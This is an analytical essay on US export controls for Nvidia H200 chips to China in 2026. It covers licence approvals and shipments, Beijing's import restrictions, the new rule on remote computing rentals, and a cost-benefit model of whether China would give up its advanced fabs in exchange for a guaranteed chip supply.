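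The tariff on a chip with a customs value of $30,000 is $7,500. Whether Nvidia absorbs that or passes it on, the tariff makes the H200 less effective at competing with Huawei, so taxing the sale makes little sense if the aim is to take Huawei's customers.

### The conditions in the January rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security turned Trump's announcement into a regulation on 15 January 2026. It would review an application case by case if the sale met these conditions:

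- The chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800 and 4,800.
- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- China and Macau together receive no more than half as much of that model as customers have received for use in the United States since its launch.
- The sale does not delay any American order or use factory capacity that chips for American customers need.
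- No military user, weapons programme or company on the Entity List gets the chips or remote access to them.
- The buyer screens its cloud customers, and the exporter gives the Bureau a list of those from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
- A cloud company does not pass on models trained on the chips to users the licence doesn't name, unless the Bureau agrees.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment.

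The Bureau could still refuse an application that met them all.

The limit of one half is stricter than it sounds because it applies to all sales since the chip's launch, not to each year's sales. If American customers had received 1.8 million H200s by the time Nvidia applied, China could have 900,000 in total. That allowance would grow only if Americans bought more H200s, and most of them would rather have newer chips. Only chips already on sale in January 2026 qualify, so the Bureau would have to amend the rule to treat a newer model the same way.

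The rule therefore offered China one large batch of an ageing chip. That suits a government that wants to limit what its rival gets, but it doesn't serve the longer-term goals of selling. Keeping Chinese developers on CUDA, or discouraging investment in Chinese fabs, would take years of sales that buyers could count on.

Gibson Dunn expected only a handful of companies to be able to use the rule. Exporters would need Chinese buyers to provide lists of their cloud customers, which Chinese law might prohibit. The firm also doubted that Congress had given the Bureau the power to police cloud services through conditions on chip exports.

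Under the rule, the Bureau kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China, so a Chinese company could apply on better terms to put H200s in Shenzhen than in Kuala Lumpur. Gibson Dunn noted that the Bureau gave no reason for this. The difference mattered once Beijing started telling companies where to put their chips.

### What Washington approved

Much of what outsiders know about the licences comes from Congress. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the records public. He used a power in the Export Control Reform Act, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

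ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 chips under 21 applications, in which Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's roughly comparable MI325X. Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 chips, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000.

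Those four companies account for 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total, and all four are on the Defense Department's list of companies it links to the Chinese military. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that some buyers joined the list only after the Bureau had approved their licences. A company on the list can still receive American exports, but the rule was supposed to keep the chips from military users, and the Commerce Department had to trust buyers that the Pentagon links to the military.

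Nvidia complained that licensing took more than half a year and allowed only limited volumes. But Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the Bureau, had pushed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Both accounts could be true, since Kessler may have been trying to speed up a slow process.

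An approval only allows a seller to ship. The records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). China received fewer than the 879,868 chips approved, probably about a tenth as many.

### What reached China

At first, no licensed H200s reached China. Within a week of the January rule, Gibson Dunn cited reports that Chinese authorities were discouraging purchases or stopping the chips at the border. By May, about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy H200s but none had received any, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kress said that month that Nvidia had earned no revenue from the H200 in China and that she didn't know whether Beijing would let any in. The 678,000 Nvidia accelerators that IDC counted in China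 in the first half of 2026 can therefore have included very few licensed H200s.

Beijing began to relent in July, when officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number of H200s if they said how many they needed and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that the total might be less than 200,000, under a quarter of what Washington had approved. Chinese AI companies were badly short of computing power, and analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease the shortage temporarily while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

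On 14 July Kessler told Congress that H200 exports to mainland China and Hong Kong had so far been "minimal" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200 chips, a tenth of what the United States had cleared each company to buy, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Every purchase needed approval from China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. now財經's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚* reports that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, mostly for Chinese customers that Beijing would not allow to buy them.

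Beijing also wanted companies to keep most of the chips outside the mainland, where they would compete less directly with Chinese ones. The American rule made that difficult, because it presumed denial of licences for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. On 31 May the Bureau had confirmed that Chinese companies still needed licences wherever they were located (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). Hong Kong suited both governments. American export law treats it as part of China, so the easier policy applied there, but it is outside the mainland's customs border. Chinese regulators told companies they could put their H200s there.

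Hong Kong has too few data centres and too little spare electricity to take large numbers of the approved chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* describes the same problem. Two sets of restrictions, written for separate purposes, had left buyers with almost nowhere to install most of the chips.

Deliveries increased in the autumn. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter ending in late October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If each chip sold for $30,000, that is about 80,000 chips. The real number could be somewhat higher or lower, because Nvidia did not publish the price and the total may include other equipment. If customs officials valued the chips at their sale price,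 the tariff brought in about $600 million.

| Stage | Number of chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell | More than 3.4 million | ABC News |
| Washington approved by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 | ABC News |
| Nvidia had in stock in August | About 500,000 | now財經 |
| Beijing was considering in July | Possibly under 200,000 | The Straits Times |
| Nvidia sold in its third quarter | About 80,000 | Estimate from $2.4 billion of revenue |

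Washington approved about a quarter of what the companies asked for, although some of the other applications may have been pending rather than refused. Beijing then cut the number much further, and for most of 2026 its restrictions limited sales more than Washington's did.

Eighty thousand H200s are too few to test whether imports would hurt Huawei. Their combined computing power equals about 6 percent of what Chinese chipmakers might produce in 2026, so the queues for domestic chips would probably have been just as long whether each H200 replaced a Chinese chip or added to the total.

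### Megaspeed and the rule on rented chips

While few H200s were entering China, Chinese companies were renting a lot of computing power abroad. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had put billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. American investigators were also looking into whether Megaspeed had diverted restricted chips to China.

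In the second week of November 2026, Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive while its board was investigating his alleged relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Unnamed American officials had said that Chinese intelligence recruited her. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Beijing called the claim groundless. The allegations affected policy whether or not they were true, because Huang had been the most influential advocate of selling to China and Megaspeed was the best-known example of what the existing controls allowed.

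Administration officials were arguing over chip sales before the scandal. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Trump had approved curbs on Nvidia's chip sales to China three times while Lutnick stalled. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the Commerce Department had delayed action on Megaspeed. When the new rule came out, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. McGuire told the Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that the Commerce Department had resisted to the end.

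The restrictions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) began when the rule was published on 19 November. Reports give different starting dates, partly because the rule was announced several days earlier. The press release is dated 15 November, and the text went on public display the next day. Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from publication, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January.

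News reports also tended to merge two separate requirements:

| | Renting to Chinese companies | Shipping to five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Data centres anywhere | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| What requires a licence | Supplying chips to a centre that rents Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 H200s | Shipping any controlled AI chip there |
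| Main exemption | Systems that recommend products or posts | Companies with American headquarters, if the exporter files reports |

The rental requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it has received its chips. An operator can't avoid it by dividing the work among connected sites, because linked data centres count as one, according to Morrison Foerster. The Bureau will decide applications case by case. It also threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing against governments that tolerate evasion.

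The exemption for recommendation systems may be hard to police. ByteDance could rent thousands of chips to choose videos for its users, which the Bureau doesn't consider a security threat, and then use the same chips to train a chatbot at night. To detect this, the data centre's operator would have to know what its customer's programs were doing, and officials would have to trust the operator to report it.

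This rule is a better test of American leverage than the H200 sales were. Chinese companies rely heavily on rented computing abroad, so losing much of it would hurt them. Beijing would have to choose between giving Washington something in return and relying more on Huawei. In early December the existing data centres were still within their 90 days, so the main effects had yet to appear.

### Nvidia stops shipping

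Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November, two days before the rule took effect, that the company was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China. Nvidia left such sales out of its forecast. Its chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was changing the company's market.

Nvidia stopped selling to China even though it still had American approval, as a spokesperson confirmed to ABC News. Either Beijing's import restrictions or the political risk of selling there during a spying scandal would have been reason enough, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. For a Chinese company still waiting for its chips, the result was the same as if Washington had cancelled the licence.

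The halt did China fairly little harm. It ended a supply that had lasted only a few months and had never been large, so it provides almost no evidence of what would happen if Washington cut off American chips after China had come to rely on them. That threat could be properly tested only after years of large deliveries.

American policy on the chips Chinese companies could buy or rent changed at least six times between early 2025 and the end of November 2026. Washington banned the H20, allowed it, charged for it, offered the H200, attached conditions to H200 sales and then restricted rentals. Some of these changes helped Chinese buyers, but a company choosing between Nvidia and Huawei for a system that must run for five years would worry about how often the policy changed as well as in which direction.

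Bessent seemed content with the sales policy. On 20 November, the day after Mast published the licence records, he said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that Washington had curtailed remote access. He meant that older chips such as the H200 needed no further limits. The administration was therefore still willing to sell China the H200, which Nvidia had stopped shipping and Beijing had mostly kept out.

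Neither government appears to have changed its position on the H200 by 5 December. Congress might still change the US position by including new limits on chip sales in the defence bill. Most of the H200s that Nvidia was holding for China in August were probably still in storage, unless it had found other customers for them.

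## Whether Beijing would accept buying without producing

The partial bargain also depends on whether Beijing will accept being a buyer. In 2026 it let in roughly a tenth of the accelerators that Washington had approved, then protested when Washington restricted the rental of similar chips abroad. These seemingly contradictory moves make sense for a government that wants foreign computing power but doesn't want it to take customers from Chinese chipmakers.

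### What acceptance could mean

China could accept American chips in three ways. It could buy them while building its own fabs as fast as it can. It could buy them and quietly slow that effort by spending less on fabs or letting quotas for Chinese chips lapse. Or it could formally give up producer autonomy, much as the United Arab Emirates gave up uranium enrichment.

The partial bargain, as Washington has practised it, requires China only to buy chips, not to stop building its own capacity to make them. The H200 licences set no conditions on Chinese fabs, and Nvidia earns the same from each chip whether or not SMIC expands.

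The tool controls may keep China short of good chips for some years whatever Beijing wants, but China could have its own EUV machines in production between 2030 and 2034. After that, a threat to stop chip deliveries would do serious harm only if China had by then slowed its efforts to make its own or given up its advanced fabs altogether.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether China had scaled back its effort to make its own AI chips. A year of lower spending might only mean that its fabs had enough foreign machines in storage, and Beijing could raise the budget again the next year. A formal pledge to give up the effort would be clearer, but someone would have to inspect the fabs to verify it.

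### Self-reliance before the controls

Chinese leaders wanted their own chip industry long before Washington restricted accelerators. In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines with targets of mass production at 16nm or 14nm by 2020 and world-class standards in the main parts of the industry by 2030. Later that year China set up a national investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan. The fund raised another 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The 2024 money, about $47 billion, would have bought nearly 1.6 million H200s at $30,000 each.

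Made in China 2025, the State Council's industrial plan of May 2015, sets a target of 70 percent self-sufficiency for core components and key materials in general, though people often describe it as a target for chips. The plan's short passage on chips calls for the ability to supply important manufacturing equipment, so tools were part of the aim from the start.

Xi Jinping has left some room for imports in his speeches. In 2016 he compared an internet company that relied on foreign components to a house built on someone else's foundations, but he also said that China could import some technologies as long as they were secure, while it had to develop others itself. He sounded less flexible in May 2018, when he told scientists that key technologies could not be asked for, bought or begged for. Washington had cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE six weeks earlier. The Communist Party's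 recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips and several other fields.

The government also creates customers for Chinese suppliers. Sam Bresnick of CSET writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) that Beijing recently told data centres to get more than half of their chips from Chinese companies, and fabs to get half of their tools from Chinese toolmakers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. It also reported that officials relaxed the rule on tools for advanced production lines, where Chinese machines were not always available. That exception suggests that Beijing will tolerate dependence on foreign tools only where Chinese companies cannot supply them.

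Analysts disagree about how much American policy affects China's push to produce for itself. Triolo, a consultant who advises companies on China, argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the controls sped up Chinese investment and produced toolmakers that now compete with American ones abroad. Bresnick thinks Beijing will keep subsidising the industry under any American policy, because it knows Washington could restrict chips again at any time. The documents from 2014 and 2015 support Bresnick on the government's intentions, but Triolo has a better case about Chinese companies, many of which bought foreign equipment until they no longer could.

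### What Chinese companies want

Chinese AI companies have mostly wanted the best chips they could get. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, encouraged by officials, had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's after repeated technical failures. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less.

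DeepSeek's later work on Huawei's software, and its plans to train on Chinese chips, show that companies can change their minds. But even a company that wants a strong Chinese chip industry would prefer its competitors to pay for it. If Alibaba buys slower chips, only its own models get worse, but every Chinese company benefits as Huawei improves. Quotas make them all contribute. Several local governments have also offered cheaper electricity to data centres that use Chinese chips, which need more power for the same work.

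Chinese officials have tried to give companies some of what they want. According to Bresnick, officials told AI labs to run finished models on Chinese chips while considering whether to allow H200s for advanced research. Labs would then use foreign chips for the work where Chinese chips are weakest.

Chinese scholars also disagree about how far China should pursue self-sufficiency. Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in the national chip industry association, urged Asian countries in September 2025 to stop building AI on Nvidia's processors. The economist Justin Yifu Lin has argued that China can keep importing technology that several countries sell, and should reserve major national efforts for technology that only the United States has. Advanced AI chips are in the latter category, so even under Lin's less strict approach, China would build its own.

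### When giving up fabs would pay

Suppose the United States offered China a guaranteed supply of accelerators if it gave up its advanced fabs. Let p be the chance that Washington cuts off the supply during the life of the deal, say ten years. G is what China gains if the supply continues, L is what it loses if the supply stops when it has no fabs of its own, and A is the value it places on autonomy itself. Compared with using only Chinese chips, renunciation pays only if:

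(1 − p)G > pL + A

Buying chips without producing them would hurt China even if every delivery arrived on time. Part of the harm would be to national pride, and part would be military. American licences bar sales to the Chinese armed forces, so they would have no legal source of advanced chips if China stopped making them.

If G is 100, L is 300 and A is 10, which are invented values, Beijing does better by renouncing production when p is below 22.5 percent. Beijing might believe that a carefully written agreement would keep p below that level.

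This test is too easy, though, because China can also buy American chips and keep its fabs. Let S be the part of G that China can get only by renouncing, mainly the money it would no longer spend on fabs. Let K be the smaller loss that a cut-off would cause if the fabs were still there. Renunciation is better than buying while building only if:

(1 − p)S > p(L − K) + A

If S and K are both 20, the three choices compare like this:

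| Chance of a cut-off | Give up fabs | Buy while building | Use only Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82 | 78 | 0 |
| 20% | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| 40% | −70 | 40 | 0 |

If p is 20 percent, giving up the fabs is still better than having no American chips, but it is worth only a sixth as much as buying while building. It becomes the best choice only if p is below about 3.3 percent, which is roughly a one-in-300 chance each year for ten years.

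Different numbers would change these thresholds, and the formula leaves out the chips China would receive before a cut-off. Even so, it probably makes renunciation look better than it is. Washington would be most likely to stop deliveries in a crisis over Taiwan, which is when China would need chips most. And p might rise once the fabs had closed, because a cut-off would then do more damage and be more tempting to use as a threat.

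Huawei used to buy American chips while also designing its own. In May 2019, days after Washington put the company on the Entity List, its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Chinese reporters that in peaceful times half the chips it used were American and half were its own, even though its own were cheaper. But TSMC made Huawei's best chips, and in 2020 the United States cut off that supply too. Huawei had protected itself against losing American chip designers but not against losing a foreign fab, which helps explain why Beijing now cares so much about chipmaking tools.

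### Terms that could change the answer

Washington would change the comparison most by refusing to sell chips to China unless China stopped building advanced fabs. China could then no longer buy chips while building fabs, and the threshold for p would go back up to 22.5 percent. But the United States would need to inspect Chinese fabs, and it would have to give up the sales if Beijing refused, and it has shown no sign of wanting to do either.

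China would find a cap on its advanced fabs easier to accept than closing them. If it kept its present 7nm lines but agreed not to add more, L might fall from 300 to 100 and A from 10 to 5. S might also fall from 20 to 15, because China would save less money. A cap would then beat unrestricted building if p were below about 10 percent.

A large reserve of new accelerators would also lower L, though it would somewhat reduce American leverage. Stricter rules on when Washington could suspend deliveries might lower p.

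### How likely is a cut-off?

Beijing's clearest evidence about p is the ZTE case. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years, after finding that it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within a month ZTE had stopped its main operations. President Trump intervened after Xi asked him to, and Washington lifted the ban in July, once ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and put another $400 million in escrow.

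The ZTE case gives Beijing reasons for both hope and fear. A direct appeal to the president saved the company, which might never have faced the ban if it had kept its agreements. But one order from Washington had stopped a company with about 75,000 employees within weeks.

Huawei got no such rescue. Its revenue fell 29 percent in 2021, the first full year after it lost TSMC, and it sold its budget phone brand, Honor. In 2023 it returned with a phone built around a 7nm chip made by SMIC. Chinese officials can reasonably conclude that ZTE survived through Trump's favour and Huawei through its own investment.

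The reversals of 2025 and 2026 suggest that p is still high. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and warns even friendly countries against relying too heavily on AI systems they don't control. Washington could reply that most of its restrictions broke no promise to China, since it had never guaranteed a supply. A formal agreement would make a cut-off less likely, but even a 3 percent annual chance compounds to 26 percent over ten years, well above what China could accept in the example.

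Much of Beijing's confidence in Washington rests on Trump. He told Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in the same article, called Trump Xi's best option and said Chinese officials attribute the latest restrictions to divisions within his administration. But a promise that depends on Trump would expire when his term ends in January 2029, long before the end of a new fab's working life.

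### Rare earths

China can also threaten the United States, which might lower p. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them. Carmakers, chipmakers and arms manufacturers use rare earths, and the shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe, according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026). China announced much broader controls in October 2025.

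The two governments then agreed a truce. Fortune (2025) reported that China would suspend the October controls for a year and issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, which would benefit American users. Washington delayed a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. The two countries traded concessions on export controls, which is more than either has offered for H200s.

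The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) described China's commitment as effectively eliminating Chinese controls on critical minerals, but China kept most of its leverage. In May 2026, China's April 2025 controls were still tightly restricting some rare earths, according to The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026). The White House said China had agreed to address the shortages, but the Chinese commerce ministry's account of that month's summit didn't mention rare earths. In September, American officials were still complaining about slow deliveries.

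Beijing has since renewed its concessions for only two months at a time. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November Beijing extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls until January. On 24 November it also extended its suspension of a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, until 27 January 2027 (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)). Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, called this a sign of goodwill and flexibility in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China still bans sales of these materials to the American military.

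Cutting off rare earths would hurt sooner than cutting off chips. Factories use up magnets every day, so their stocks can run out within weeks, whereas installed chips keep working. Triolo expects the mineral controls to restrain American policy towards China for a decade. Bresnick, who wants tighter chip controls, agrees that the mineral controls frightened Washington into a softer policy.

But they have not stopped new restrictions. The United States restricted rented computing in November 2026, during the truce and days before a summit. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later the ministry extended the gallium suspension anyway. It may be saving the countermeasures for January, or it may doubt that they would help.

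Rare earths are also a poor long-term substitute for fabs. The United States is paying for new mines and refineries, so China's threat to withhold rare earths should weaken, although Triolo thinks replacing the supply will take many years. If China closed its fabs and relied on rare earths for protection, it could lose that protection before it could rebuild the fabs.

In an April 2020 speech, later published in the Party journal Qiushi, Xi said he wanted other countries' supply chains to depend more on China, so that China could deter them from cutting it off. He also wanted China to have supply chains it controlled itself. A government that plans to use other countries' dependence this way will expect Washington to do the same to China.

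### Aircraft engines and other things China buys

China depends on foreign suppliers for some important goods, and has done so for airliner engines for decades. Its C919 airliner, in service since 2023, uses engines from CFM, a joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran. From late May to early July 2025, during the dispute over rare earths, the United States suspended some exports to the C919's maker, including engine technology. China kept buying the engines afterward, and in May 2026 it agreed to buy 200 Boeing aircraft, according to NewKerala's *White House Reveals Major US-China Trade and Iran Accords, Omits Taiwan* (2026).

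This is good evidence that Beijing can tolerate dependence even after a cut-off. But airlines need engines that foreign regulators have certified, and a bad engine can kill passengers, while a bad AI chip only wastes time and electricity. China can also buy Airbus planes when it quarrels with Washington, though many of those use American engines or parts.

However, China is still trying to make its own engines while buying foreign ones, as it is with chips. A state company is developing the CJ-1000A to replace the CFM engine on the C919, and China's newer fighters have moved from Russian engines to Chinese ones.

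Beijing did once ease off making its own airliners. In the 1970s engineers in Shanghai built the Y-10, which first flew in 1980. The government let the project die in the mid-1980s, when Shanghai began assembling planes for the American company McDonnell Douglas. The Y-10 was heavy and unlikely to sell, so buying was sensible at the time, but many Chinese people now remember it as a mistake. Xi drew that lesson in 2014 on a visit to the maker of the C919 airliner, where he recalled an old saying that buying is better than making and renting is better than buying, and said China had to reverse it.

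China imports most of its soybeans and oil, but it can buy them from several countries and has limited ability to produce enough at home. In both trade wars with Trump it bought more soybeans from Brazil, but it has no comparable alternative to American accelerators.

China has formally given up making at least one class of product. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, it stopped making CFCs for most uses and received international money to help its factories change over. But the treaty also bound the rich countries, which had to stop first, and substitutes were available from more than one supplier. If China alone promised to stop making advanced chips, its main rival could still make as many as it liked.

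### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 without announcing any agreement on AI chips or chipmaking tools. After their Beijing meeting in May, the US trade representative said they had not discussed chip export controls, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The two leaders had discussed shared standards for AI safety but signed nothing.

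In Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to start a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these alongside a tariff deal and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo, but nothing about chips or chipmaking tools. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that the two governments extended their trade truce by two months and left rare earths and technology restrictions for the next round of talks.

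The AI dialogue concerns different problems. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in charge of them (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Those talks could make AI safer without either government changing its export rules.

The American rule on rented computing took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, which made chips harder to avoid. Chinese officials had already called the rule "typical economic coercion" (蔺, 2026, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*). It isn't clear whether Trump and Xi discussed it in private. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after the meeting (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs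 And Chip Controls Unresolved* (EconoTimes, 2026) found no new agreement on advanced technology or rare earths. The truce runs out on 10 January 2027, though the two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

China's public demands are mostly general. It wants Washington to stop adding export controls and to settle disputes through consultation. In August 2025, before the truce, the Financial Times reported China's most revealing specific request, which was for the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory. That memory would help Huawei produce its own AI chips, whereas Washington was offering China the H20, a finished chip.

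### Whether Beijing would agree to more

Beijing has a serious reason to accept more than it does now. If AI's most important effects will come in the next few years, chips that arrive in 2027 are worth far more than fabs that start production in 2032. Chinese companies are short of computing power, and the November rule could make the shortage worse. Rare earths also give Beijing some protection against a sudden cut-off.

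A temporary cap might therefore appeal to Beijing. China could promise not to expand its advanced fabs for five years while keeping its present 7nm lines and continuing its EUV research. It would give up less than it appeared to, since it probably can't produce chips in large numbers with its own EUV machines before 2030 anyway. In return, it could ask for a large, guaranteed supply of chips better than the H200. Xi could present the cap to the Chinese public as a pause in one kind of investment rather than a renunciation.

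But China would give up little by accepting the cap, because it would mostly cover years when China could not expand much anyway. The United States would get little from it unless it also covered research or lasted well into the 2030s, and by then Beijing would be giving up something it could use. Beijing would also worry that a new president or Congress might cancel the deliveries after China had lost several years of investment.

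The case against a longer or permanent commitment is much stronger. Xi has told his country for a decade that it can't rely on buying key technologies. The likely seller is the United States, China's main rival, which has repeatedly cut off Chinese companies and won't supply China's military at all. Most importantly, Washington already offers the H200 without asking China to slow its own chipmaking, so Beijing would be making a concession to get chips it can already buy without one.

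Beijing will probably keep buying some foreign chips, mainly for training models, while reserving as much of the market as it can for Chinese ones. It might let in more during a shortage and fewer as Huawei's output grows. It might delay some new fabs in return for a very good offer. To commit to relying on foreign chips permanently, it would have to trust Washington more than even some American allies still do.
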